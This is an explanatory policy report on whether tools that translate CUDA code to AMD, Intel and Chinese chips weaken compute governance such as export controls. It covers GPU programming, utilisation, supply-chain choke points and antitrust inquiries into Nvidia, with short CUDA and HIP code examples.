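# Whether compute governance survives software that frees AI programs from Nvidia's chips

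## Background: AI chips, their software and the rules that act on them

Compute governance means steering AI development through rules on the chips and data centres it needs. The United States, for example, restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China. Much of the world's AI software runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company. Much of the underlying code runs only on those chips because programmers wrote it for CUDA, Nvidia's platform of language, compiler, libraries and drivers. Tools now exist that let this code run on other makers' chips. Whether they weaken the rules depends on whether the rules worked because developers relied on Nvidia's software or because good hardware was scarce.

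### What an AI chip does

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. To process a sentence, the program turns the words into numbers, multiplies those by one matrix of weights, applies a simple function to the result, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on through many layers. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, since each of the n² numbers in the result is a sum of n products. For n = 4,096, that is about 137 billion operations. But none of the 16.8 million numbers in the result depends on any other, so a processor can work on thousands of them at once.

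An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of work. Many are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed to draw images in games. Google designed the TPU and Huawei designed the Ascend for neural networks. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the multiplication above would take about a seventh of a millisecond.

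Training sets the weights. The program makes a prediction, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words of text. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations in training when Sastry, Heim and colleagues published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A single H100 sustaining 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 7,900 years for a run of that size, so a developer would need about 29,000 of them to finish in 100 days. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 90 to 100 days to train, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The largest run recorded by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the same assumptions, it would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

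The computation that went into notable models doubled roughly every six months over the decade before 2024, as Sastry and colleagues report, while GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. They usually have to keep the chips close together because a large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of the model and must constantly exchange results with the others over fast links.

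AI data centres have grown accordingly. Analysts compare them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the peak performance of a site's mix of chips. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At the end of May 2026, the largest was Meta's Prometheus site, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Companies use the same kinds of chip to train models and to run finished ones for customers, and running them takes up most AI compute.

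### From PyTorch to the chip

Researchers rarely program an AI chip directly. They write in a framework, usually PyTorch, a free Python library that Meta released in 2016. In PyTorch, a matrix multiplication is one short line, `C = A @ B`, with nothing in it specific to Nvidia. The program does have to name the device that holds the data, which is `cuda` for an Nvidia chip. Apart from that, the same line works on any chip if someone has connected PyTorch to the chip's own software.

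On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes the request to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. (Another Nvidia library, cuDNN, covers other operations common in neural networks.) Everything from this layer down is Nvidia's own. cuBLAS contains many ready-made kernels, small programs that run on the chip and carry out one operation each. It picks a kernel that suits the size of the matrices, the number format and the model of chip.

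A kernel describes the work of a single thread, and the chip runs many threads in parallel. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* shows about the simplest case, a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread works out its own position, fetches the two numbers there, adds them and stores the sum. In a kernel for matrix multiplication, each group of threads computes one rectangular tile of the result. The group copies the strips of A and B that it needs into a small, fast memory on the chip and multiplies from there, so that the arithmetic units do not sit idle waiting for data. The best tile size depends on how much fast memory the chip has and how quickly data arrives, so a kernel tuned for one chip may run correctly but slowly on another.

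Programmers write most CUDA kernels in an extended form of C++. Nvidia's compiler first turns them into PTX, an intermediate code for an idealised processor that nobody manufactures. In Nvidia's example, the PTX has 22 instructions. Only one adds the two numbers, and most of the others locate, fetch and store them. A second step turns the PTX into a binary, which contains the instructions for one family of chips. A binary compiled for a chip that Nvidia classes as version 8.6 will not load on a version 9.0 chip or on an AMD chip.

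PTX exists largely to solve this problem. A finished program can carry several binaries and a copy of the PTX, and the driver, the software that controls the chip, chooses among them. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* likens the driver to an operating system for the GPU. If one of the binaries fits the chip, the driver loads it, as it usually does for cuBLAS, whose kernels Nvidia compiles in advance. If none fits, the driver compiles the PTX into one that does. A program built in 2018 that includes PTX can therefore run on a 2025 chip. This works only on Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia's driver doesn't produce code for any others.

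The Nvidia-specific part of the stack begins just below the code that the researcher writes, and a researcher who uses only standard operations may never touch it. But teams that want more speed write their own kernels. For example, FlashAttention-3, a fast method for one of the most computationally demanding steps in a language model, was released for a single generation of Nvidia chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote parts of its code directly in PTX. To run such code on a different chip, developers have to replace or translate it at some level, and the available tools differ mainly in the level at which they work, from the source code down to the PTX.

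### How CUDA became the default

CUDA started as a way to use gaming hardware for other work. Nvidia (2006) unveiled it on 8 November 2006 and promised to solve complex problems at up to 100 times the speed of traditional approaches. The first chips to support it went into graphics cards priced at $599 and $449, whose initial market was "hardcore gamers", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). A public test version of the programming kit followed in February 2007. Nvidia (2007) named bioscience, financial modelling and seismic processing for oil and gas exploration as suitable uses, but did not mention AI.

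Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, attributes much of CUDA's success over other platforms to Nvidia's decision to keep it working across the whole product line and from one generation to the next. A student could learn CUDA on a cheap gaming card and later run the same code on an expensive data-centre chip, and every program written for CUDA made the platform more useful to the next buyer. Nvidia was also lucky that in 2012 researchers used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. When Google released the framework TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch a year later, Nvidia did the laborious work of tuning its libraries for both. Google and Meta had other priorities and let Nvidia do this. Makers of rival chips then had to match a body of software that kept growing while they copied it.

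Lattner runs Modular, a company that sells an alternative to CUDA, so he has a commercial interest in describing Nvidia's hold as strong and regrettable. But Nvidia's own documents support at least his account of compatibility. PTX provides that compatibility, and Nvidia listed support for PTX in the notes to CUDA 1.0.

Nvidia's chips still dominate open AI research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips that open AI papers mention, projects Nvidia's share for the year at about 91 per cent. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 to 472, and those of Huawei's Ascend 910 from 137 to 213, both from a very low base. The publisher is an investment firm, and its count misses whatever companies do without publishing. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, mostly in its own TPUs, which do not run CUDA. In the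 third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s. CUDA is the default for people who buy their chips on the market, but a company with enough engineers can build a separate stack, and at least one, Google, has done so on a very large scale.

### Why governments look to chips

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern and give four reasons.

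Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest data centres cover the area of several football fields. Outsiders can find many of them. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and seeing the building does not reveal which programs run in it. Sastry and colleagues add that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

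It is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. No one can do this with a published algorithm or a leaked model, because anyone can easily copy the file and the original owner cannot recall the copies. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations per second each can perform, but nobody can measure talent this way. The data sheet lists peak speed, and the share of that peak a real program achieves, called its utilisation, depends partly on the software.

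Finally, AI chips come from a *concentrated supply chain*. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC in Taiwan held about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A rule applied at one of these choke points affects everyone downstream. Ownership has also become concentrated, with five American companies holding 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This fourth property may be the least durable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases its case for compute governance on the first three and treats concentration in chip manufacturing as a temporary opportunity that is already shrinking. ASML and TSMC would keep their positions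 whatever software the chips ran, whereas Nvidia owes part of its share to CUDA.

Three uses of compute governance matter for the question of software. Export controls ban the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to certain countries, or require a licence for it. The legal thresholds depend on what a chip can do. Monitoring means finding out where chips are, who uses them and for what. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls locating chips "often a necessary step" towards verifying anything else about them. Compute accounting means estimating how much computation a model, a company or a country has used or could use.

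Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a large fraction of AI governance research and regulation assumes chips are a good place to intervene, and they list whether this assumption is sound as an open question. They say it could be undermined by the theft of trained models, better algorithms, training spread over many sites, open release of models, and new supply chains for chips. They do not list software that moves CUDA programs to other hardware, although a new supply chain would be much less useful to its customers without such software.

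## Software lock-in and hardware scarcity: two different constraints

A developer that cannot get as much computing as it wants may be limited by software lock-in or hardware scarcity. *Software lock-in* is dependence on one maker's chips because moving existing software and skills to other chips is expensive. *Hardware scarcity* is a shortage of chips, whatever software they run. Translation tools can reduce lock-in, but they do not increase the world's supply of chips.

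Software lock-in and hardware scarcity often occur together. When France's Autorité de la concurrence consulted the industry in early 2024, companies complained of both (*Opinion 24-A-05 on the competitive functioning of the generative artificial intelligence sector*, 2024). GPUs were hard to get because demand had surged and the supply of semiconductors was limited. Most developers also relied on Nvidia's CUDA, and one respondent described the use of ROCm, AMD's equivalent, as very marginal. Blablová and Rahman find both problems in China, where factories cannot make enough good chips and the software for those chips is immature (*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, 2025).

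### Usable compute

The calculation that a developer can get out of its chips is the product of three numbers:

usable compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation

Peak performance is the data-sheet speed in a given number format. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a real workload achieves, counting only the operations that the model itself requires. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word): two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 42 billion operations per token. If each H100 processes 10,000 tokens a second, it performs 4.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 42 per cent of its peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent.

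Even among developers who use only Nvidia chips, the share of peak speed they reach varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion operations per second on each H100, or 56 per cent of the chip's peak of 989 trillion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent on Nvidia's newer B300, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. Much of the variation comes from how the chips work together. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, placing a job on machines scattered at random can slow it by a factor of two or three, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. So a low figure for a program on AMD or Huawei chips does not by itself show how much speed was lost by leaving CUDA. Measuring that loss requires running the same model on Nvidia's chips and the other maker's.

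A developer with several kinds of chip can multiply the number of chips, their peak performance and their utilisation for each kind, then add the results. Complete lock-in to Nvidia means that utilisation is zero on every other kind of chip, however many are for sale. A translation layer raises it above zero, and engineers can raise it further by tuning the kernels. Scarcity affects the other two factors. Low factory output limits the number of chips, and an export rule that bars the fastest models limits the peak performance of those still available.

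Lock-in also delays the use of new chips, and the formula leaves out this delay. If new chips sit idle for three months of their first year while engineers port the software, the developer loses a quarter of that year's computing, however well it uses the chips afterwards. Sellers sometimes share the porting work. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei, for example, has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help port their CUDA training code.

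The two constraints overlap, because hardware also limits utilisation. Many operations in a neural network spend more time fetching numbers from memory than calculating with them, and a chip with slow memory will do these slowly however good its software is. Huawei's Ascend 910C moves about 3.2 terabytes per second between memory and processor, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200.

Blablová and Rahman estimate that Huawei's 910C reaches about 80 per cent of its peak speed on large matrix multiplications, compared with 70 to 75 per cent for Nvidia's H100. That would leave little room for better software to speed up this operation on the 910C, but the estimate may be too high. They applied DeepSeek's finding that the 910C delivers 60 per cent of an H100's performance to the H100's theoretical peak. If DeepSeek was comparing measured speeds, the 910C reached only about 56 to 60 per cent of its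 own peak, and better software might add a good deal.

### Better algorithms are a separate matter

Many writers on AI use a broader measure, *effective compute*, which also counts better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute doubles, although the chips perform no more operations per second. A new model design that needs fewer operations likewise raises only effective compute, whereas FlashAttention-3 also raises usable compute, because it runs an existing step of a language model faster and so increases utilisation. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly separates the work a model requires from the systems that deliver it, and counts kernels, scheduling and utilisation as part of those systems.

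A common objection to export controls is about algorithms and has little to do with CUDA. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and that DeepSeek showed clever software and algorithms can also cut the cost. That could be true even if all AI programs kept running on Nvidia's chips, which DeepSeek itself used for training.

Better algorithms also do not straightforwardly replace chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithms made training more than 10,000 times as efficient over ten years, while the computation used grew ten-million-fold. Its own analysis suggests that much of the efficiency gain appears only at large scale, so developers with the most compute have benefited most. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single number, effective compute, but acknowledges that it hides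 such differences. For instance, algorithms may reduce the compute needed to match an existing model faster than they improve the best models.

### Few chips or poor software: an example with toy numbers

Suppose one country has 200,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. Export controls limit a second country to chips with 40 per cent of that peak. Its software is poor at first, but a perfect translator then raises its utilisation to the first country's level.

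| Second country | Chips | Utilisation | Usable compute (operations per second) | Share of the first country's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few chips, poor software | 20,000 | 10% | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1% |
| Few chips, perfect translation | 20,000 | 40% | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4% |
| Plentiful chips, poor software | 400,000 | 10% | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 20% |
| Plentiful chips, perfect translation | 400,000 | 40% | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 80% |

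The translator quadruples usable compute in both cases. With few chips, the country still has only 4 per cent of its rival's usable compute, and even 100 per cent utilisation, which no real workload achieves, would raise that only to 10 per cent. With plentiful chips, the translator nearly closes the gap and adds twenty times as much compute as it does with few chips. Because the factors multiply, better software adds more compute for a country that already has more chips.

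More chips can also make up for poor software. At 10 per cent utilisation, the second country would match its rival with 2 million chips, if it could make and power them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes a similar prediction by Sastry and colleagues, that people without high-end chips will look for ways to use larger quantities of lower-grade ones. This is probably harder than in the toy example. Utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time exchanging results. A national total is also of little use for a single large training run if the chips are split among dozens of companies, as Blablová and Rahman say Huawei's chips are in China.

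### Where the choke points are

Lock-in helps make the chip designer one of the supply chain's choke points. Nvidia owns no chip factory, and customers stay with it partly because of the quality of its chips and partly because of CUDA. Perfect translation of CUDA code would remove only the second reason.

Scarcity arises at later stages, which every chip designer has to pass through. One is manufacturing, which is done by companies called foundries. TSMC makes AMD's leading AI chips as well as Nvidia's, so a customer who uses a translation layer to switch from Nvidia to AMD moves an order from one TSMC client to another. American and Taiwanese rules restrict TSMC from making advanced chips for companies in mainland China, so Huawei depends mainly on SMIC, a Chinese foundry. In mid-2025, according to Blablová and Rahman, fewer than half of the chips that SMIC produced on its 7-nanometre process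 worked, against about 90 per cent at TSMC. SMIC therefore had to process at least about 1.8 times as much silicon for the same number of working chips.

Another bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips. A handful of companies make it, and the United States restricts its export to China. The bottleneck furthest upstream is lithography, where ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that other equipment could produce high-end chips, but with a significant loss of efficiency. They also describe the supply chain as inelastic, meaning that even a large rise in demand does not quickly produce more chips. If software translation sent many of Nvidia's customers to other chip designers, those designers would still have to compete for the same factory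 space and memory.

### The argument that translation defeats compute governance

The worry about translation is an argument with four premises:

1. The controlled chips matter mainly because AI software runs only on them.
2. Translation makes that software run acceptably on other chips.
3. Enough other chips exist beyond the rules' reach.
4. The rules work only through the dominant vendor.

If all four are true, good translation tools defeat compute governance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that controls push America's adversaries to build an alternative computing ecosystem, which it calls "an inevitable outcome", and that compute governance will then no longer be viable as a foreign policy tool. But an ecosystem includes chips and factories as well as software, so the paper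 is predicting much more than good translation tools.

One could test whether controlled chips matter mainly for their software by offering a developer two chips, one controlled and one not, that run its programs equally well. The premise is true if the developer doesn't care which it gets, and false if it will still pay considerably more for the controlled chip or buys it because the other is sold out. Existing data rarely come close to such an experiment. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. Lock-in would explain that, but so would a lack of good Chinese chips, and they think manufacturing is probably the more important reason.

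Other sources emphasise one constraint over the other. Pan, writing in the *South China Morning Post* in 2024, calls dependence on CUDA a weak link in China's effort to become self-sufficient in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, takes Huawei's limited output as "evidence that the controls are working". These claims are compatible, since a country can be short of chips and also use the ones it has badly.

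How well translated software must run depends on what else the buyer can get. At launch, Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $16,000 for a peak of 376 trillion operations per second, and the H100 cost about $44,000 for 989 trillion, so peak performance per dollar was roughly the same. If a port reaches only half the H100's utilisation, each useful operation costs twice as much in chips, and the buyer must also pay for engineers and extra electricity. A company free to buy either chip would stay with Nvidia, but one that cannot legally buy the H100 may accept the port. Translation software could therefore weaken an export control even if it fails in the open market.

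The premise that software can free AI programs from Nvidia's chips is true if whole training runs, on many chips at once, give correct results at a cost restricted buyers will accept, and if the tools keep up as AI software changes. A fast port of one kernel is much weaker evidence. Lattner (2025), in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?*, argues that CUDA translators provide compatibility but "never great performance", because programmers write modern CUDA kernels around the arithmetic units and memory of Nvidia's chips. His company competes with translators as well as with CUDA, but the technical point is sound. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, calls switching costs "significant, but surmountable" and says that Chinese developers are already planning for them.

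Whether enough other chips exist beyond the rules' reach depends on whether the rules cover their makers and how many chips those makers can produce. AMD sells large numbers of capable chips, but as an American company it is also subject to American export rules. A rule on American sales doesn't reach Huawei's chips, but restrictions on foundries, memory and lithography limit how many it can make. It reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China. How many chips are enough depends on the purpose. Running a finished model for a small number of users takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, so there may be enough for that use but not for training.

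*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Smuggling weakens export controls, but the smuggled chips already run CUDA, so their buyers don't need translation software. The smuggling therefore doesn't support the argument that such software undermines compute governance.

This premise is also tied to the claim that controlled chips matter mainly for their software. If other chips are too few or too slow, the controlled ones matter for their hardware as well. Showing that alternatives are scarce therefore undermines both premises.

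A compute rule depends on Nvidia if it names the company, relies on its sales records or uses features that only its chips have. Rules that cover any chip above a set performance don't depend on Nvidia, and neither do rules that apply earlier in the supply chain, such as the restrictions on ASML's chipmaking machines. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whichever company's chips performed them. A regulator might still find it harder to check that number on unfamiliar hardware.

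Software that lets AI programs run on other companies' chips can weaken some rules more than others. An export control can still work, even if the software translates programs very well, as long as the alternative chips are scarce or the control covers them too. Monitoring is more vulnerable to a change of vendor. If a government relied on a tracking feature built into Nvidia's chips, a developer would escape it by moving to AMD, even though AMD's chips are subject to the same export rules.

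### Lock-in as a competition problem

Lock-in is convenient for a regulator that wants to reach the whole market through one company, but competition authorities regard the same dependence as a possible harm. In its 2024 opinion, France's Autorité de la concurrence wrote that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train large models, and reported concern in the industry about dependence on CUDA. It listed price fixing, restricted supply and unfair contract terms among the risks respondents had raised. The opinion assessed the sector and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law, though the authority had raided the company's French offices in September 2023.

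Benoît Cœuré, president of the French competition authority, confirmed in July 2024 that it was investigating Nvidia and said the company would face charges "if the investigation is fruitful" (Patton, 2024, *French competition authority confirms investigation into Nvidia*). On 9 July 2026, the head of the authority's investigators said they were close to finishing (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). They must then either issue a statement of objections, to which Nvidia could reply before a final ruling, or close the case (GDN Online).

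In September 2026, Stanciuc reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia and Groq, a designer of specialised AI chips, had structured their deal as a licensing agreement to avoid an antitrust review (Stanciuc 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Groq's founder went to work for Nvidia. In October the department was also reviewing whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would give it control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A broader antitrust investigation of Nvidia has been going on for years (Hess 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). These inquiries matter for the choke point at the chip designer even where CUDA is not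 the issue, because if Nvidia absorbed its rivals, developers would have fewer chips to move to, however good the translation tools became.

So competition policy and compute governance have conflicting aims. A competition authority wants customers to be able to leave Nvidia cheaply, while a government that governs AI through Nvidia wants them to stay. The authority might, for example, stop Nvidia from enforcing the clause in its CUDA licence against translation layers. Tom's Hardware found that clause in the documentation installed with CUDA 11.6 and later. Some in the United States even want to sell chips to China to preserve China's dependence on CUDA, an argument that CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says has "some merit". Sastry and colleagues count a concentrated supply chain among the advantages of compute governance, but acknowledge that competition authorities have been exploring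 ways to make the same markets less concentrated.

A competition remedy aimed at CUDA would conflict with compute governance only to a limited extent, because chip production would still depend on TSMC, the memory makers and ASML. AMD would probably get most of the immediate benefit, and the export rules already cover its chips. But a competition authority could not limit the resulting software to AMD's customers, and Huawei's engineers could adapt any parts that were public.

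## Translating source code: HIP and similar tools

One way to move a CUDA program to another maker's chips is to convert its source code, the text its programmers wrote. To make this easier, AMD designed HIP, a programming interface for its own GPUs that closely copies CUDA. Most CUDA functions have a HIP counterpart that does the same job under almost the same name, so AMD's free HIPIFY tools can do much of the conversion by changing names.

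The simpler of HIP's two main tools, hipify-perl, searches the text for CUDA names and replaces them. Pawsey's *Porting Cuda Codes to HIP*, a guide from an Australian supercomputing centre, illustrates the method with a one-line command that changes every "cuda" to "hip". The other tool, hipify-clang, parses the program into a tree representing its structure and converts that. According to AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP*, hipify-clang is more powerful but, unlike hipify-perl, it needs code that compiles and a machine with CUDA installed.

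### A short program before and after

The CUDA program below doubles every number in a list. The kernel, marked `__global__`, runs on the GPU. The function `run` is host code, which runs on the computer's ordinary processor and manages the GPU.

```
#include <cuda_runtime.h>

__global__ void doubleAll(float *x, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) x[i] = 2 * x[i];
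}

void run(float *list, int n) {
    float *x;
    size_t size = n * sizeof(float);
    cudaMalloc(&x, size);
    cudaMemcpy(x, list, size, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
    doubleAll<<<(n + 255) / 256, 256>>>(x, n);
    cudaMemcpy(list, x, size, cudaMemcpyDeviceToHost);
    cudaFree(x);
}
```

`cudaMalloc` reserves memory on the GPU, and `cudaMemcpy` copies the list there. The line with the triple angle brackets starts the kernel with enough groups of 256 threads to cover the list. A list of 1,000 numbers takes four groups, or 1,024 threads, and the last 24 threads do nothing because their position `i` is past the end of the list. The program then copies the results back and frees the memory.

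HIPIFY changes the top line to `#include <hip/hip_runtime.h>`, leaves the kernel alone and turns the host function into this:

```
void run(float *list, int n) {
    float *x;
    size_t size = n * sizeof(float);
    hipMalloc(&x, size);
    hipMemcpy(x, list, size, hipMemcpyHostToDevice);
    doubleAll<<<(n + 255) / 256, 256>>>(x, n);
    hipMemcpy(list, x, size, hipMemcpyDeviceToHost);
    hipFree(x);
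}
```

Seven names have changed, and AMD's compiler can build the program for an AMD chip. Larger programs can be nearly as easy to convert. AMD's guide includes a trial scan of an image filter from Nvidia's sample programs. HIPIFY would make 15 replacements in 512 lines, 13 in the main host file and 2 in the file that contains the kernels.

PyTorch's developers use the same method on a much larger scale. AMD's *PyTorch compatibility* (2025) explains that PyTorch includes tools that generate its HIP code from its CUDA code. Researchers who run a standard PyTorch model on an AMD chip therefore rely on translated CUDA code without translating any themselves.

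### What does not carry over

Text replacement fails when a function's full name never appears in the source code. CUDA programmers often assemble function names from pieces using macros, which are short abbreviations that the compiler expands. AMD warns that HIPIFY may miss some of these names. These failures are easy to find because the program usually won't compile.

Inline PTX is harder to translate. CUDA programmers can insert lines of PTX into a C++ kernel to control exactly which instructions the chip runs. Renaming functions doesn't translate these lines, so somebody has to work out what each one does and write an equivalent, as Scaleway's *Can Your CUDA Code Run on All GPUs?* points out. For example, the PTX instruction `lop3` combines three numbers bit by bit in a single step. In an example from Spectral Compute's *Ahead-Of-Time Compilation of CUDA for HPC platforms* (2026), an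 AMD chip needs two instructions for the same result. One such line is easy to replace, but teams that write PTX to gain speed, as DeepSeek did, may have many of them in their most important kernels.

Another difference, the number of threads that run together, can produce wrong answers without any warning. A GPU runs its threads in fixed-size groups called warps, and the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction together. A warp has 32 threads on every Nvidia GPU and 64 on AMD's data-centre GPUs, and programmers often write CUDA kernels for exactly 32. If each thread holds a number and the warp has to add them all up, each thread can add the number held by the thread 16 places away, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five steps, every thread has the total. With 64 threads this takes a sixth step, which Spectral Compute's *Inline PTX support* adds in its version for larger warps. If the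 programmer forgets that step, the converted kernel compiles and runs but produces two separate totals, one for each half of the warp. Kernels may also use a 32-bit number to record which threads are active, with one bit per thread, which leaves no room for the other 32 threads in a 64-thread warp.

Even a keyword that exists in both languages can mean different things in each. Programmers use `__launch_bounds__` to tell the compiler how much work the chip should handle at once, so that the compiler can divide up the chip's fast storage. CUDA counts this work in groups of threads, while HIP counts it in warps. AMD's formula for its data-centre chips converts a 2 in CUDA code with groups of 256 threads to a 4 in HIP. If the programmer leaves the 2 in place, the program still gives the right answer but may run more slowly.

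Most of an AI chip's speed comes from units that multiply small blocks of matrices, and Nvidia's units use different block sizes from AMD's. Spectral Compute shows how one Nvidia instruction, which multiplies a 16-by-8 matrix by an 8-by-8 one, could become eight AMD matrix instructions, with other instructions in between to rearrange the numbers. The translated code can be correct but much slower than a kernel designed around AMD's block sizes.

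HIPIFY also cannot convert Nvidia's libraries. Nvidia does not publish the source code of cuBLAS, for example, so AMD had to write its own matrix library, rocBLAS, and HIPIFY redirects the program to it. Most CUDA libraries now have such a counterpart. Where one is missing, programmers have to write the functions themselves. AMD's *HIPIFY documentation* also tells programmers to review, test and tune every converted program.

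### SCALE, SYCLomatic and MUSIFY

Spectral Compute, a London company with about 30 employees, sells a compiler called SCALE that lets developers use their CUDA source without converting it. They compile it with the same commands they would use for Nvidia's compiler. SCALE turns the kernels, including any inline PTX, directly into instructions for AMD chips. It supplies its own versions of CUDA's functions and passes some library calls on to AMD's libraries. Where AMD's warps have 64 threads, SCALE can run two 32-thread warps side by side in each.

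CUDA has no formal specification, so whatever Nvidia's compiler accepts is in effect the standard. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* calls this the "CUDA dialect problem". The compiler accepts some code that breaks the rules of C++, and real programs contain such code. Spectral Compute therefore has to reproduce Nvidia's quirks as well as its documented functions, and it can discover many of the quirks only by compiling other people's programs.

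In April 2026, Spectral Compute reported that SCALE covered 90 per cent of the functions in CUDA's main interface, 70 per cent of those in the lower-level driver interface and all of cuBLAS. It was testing SCALE on 23 open-source projects, including llama.cpp, a program for running language models. By its own count, 8 of 15 listed projects that worked with SCALE had no HIP version. But these figures leave out much of what AI developers use. In July, TechSpot reported that support for PyTorch was only planned and that the company was still working on other libraries, such as cuDNN. According to the release notes in Spectral Compute's *What's new?* (2026), in February SCALE also still lacked matrix operations on floating-point numbers of 8 bits or fewer, the formats with which the newest AI chips reach their highest speeds.

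Spectral Compute advertises that SCALE runs code up to 5.94 times as fast as HIP on AMD chips. This is the best result from the company's own tests. It compares two compilers on AMD hardware, so it doesn't measure how much speed a program loses when it is moved off Nvidia's chips.

Intel's SYCLomatic converts CUDA into SYCL, an open standard for programming many makers' chips in C++. SYCL code looks quite different from CUDA code, so SYCLomatic has to restructure programs, whereas HIPIFY mostly renames things. According to TechSpot, SYCLomatic converts about 90 per cent of the code and leaves the rest to programmers. That remaining tenth could easily account for most of the work if it includes hand-tuned kernels. The resulting program isn't tied to Intel, because compilers can also turn SYCL into code for Nvidia and AMD chips. However, Atif, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating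 Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection*, found that some of these compilers run kernels one after another when the program should run them at the same time.

Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU company, has taken AMD's approach. Its platform, MUSA, imitates CUDA, and its MUSIFY tool replaces the CUDA names in a program with MUSA ones, so that `cudaMalloc` becomes `musaMalloc`. Moore Threads also had to write a compiler and libraries for its chips, which is harder than renaming, and the speed of a converted program depends mainly on them. There are few independent measurements of how much code MUSIFY converts or how fast the converted code runs. Other Chinese chip makers have also modelled their software on CUDA, according to Scaleway.

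### Running, running correctly and running fast

A converted program *runs* if it compiles and finishes without crashing. It *runs correctly* if it gives the same results as on Nvidia's chips, apart from small rounding differences. It *runs fast* if it uses the new chip about as well as a program written for that chip would. A program can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Figures such as SYCLomatic's 90 per cent measure only how much code a tool converts.

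*CrossTL* (Niketan, Shrivastva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that runs but gives a wrong answer. The program tests whether x + 1 is greater than x. In the graphics language GLSL, adding 1 to the largest possible integer wraps around to a negative number, so the test is false for that integer. Apple's Metal language leaves this case undefined, and Apple's compiler simplifies the test to "always true". Several translators copied the line from GLSL to Metal, and the resulting program compiled without errors or warnings but gave the wrong answer. CUDA and HIP have the same rules for such operations, so this danger is small with HIPIFY, but it is greater with tools that translate between less similar languages.

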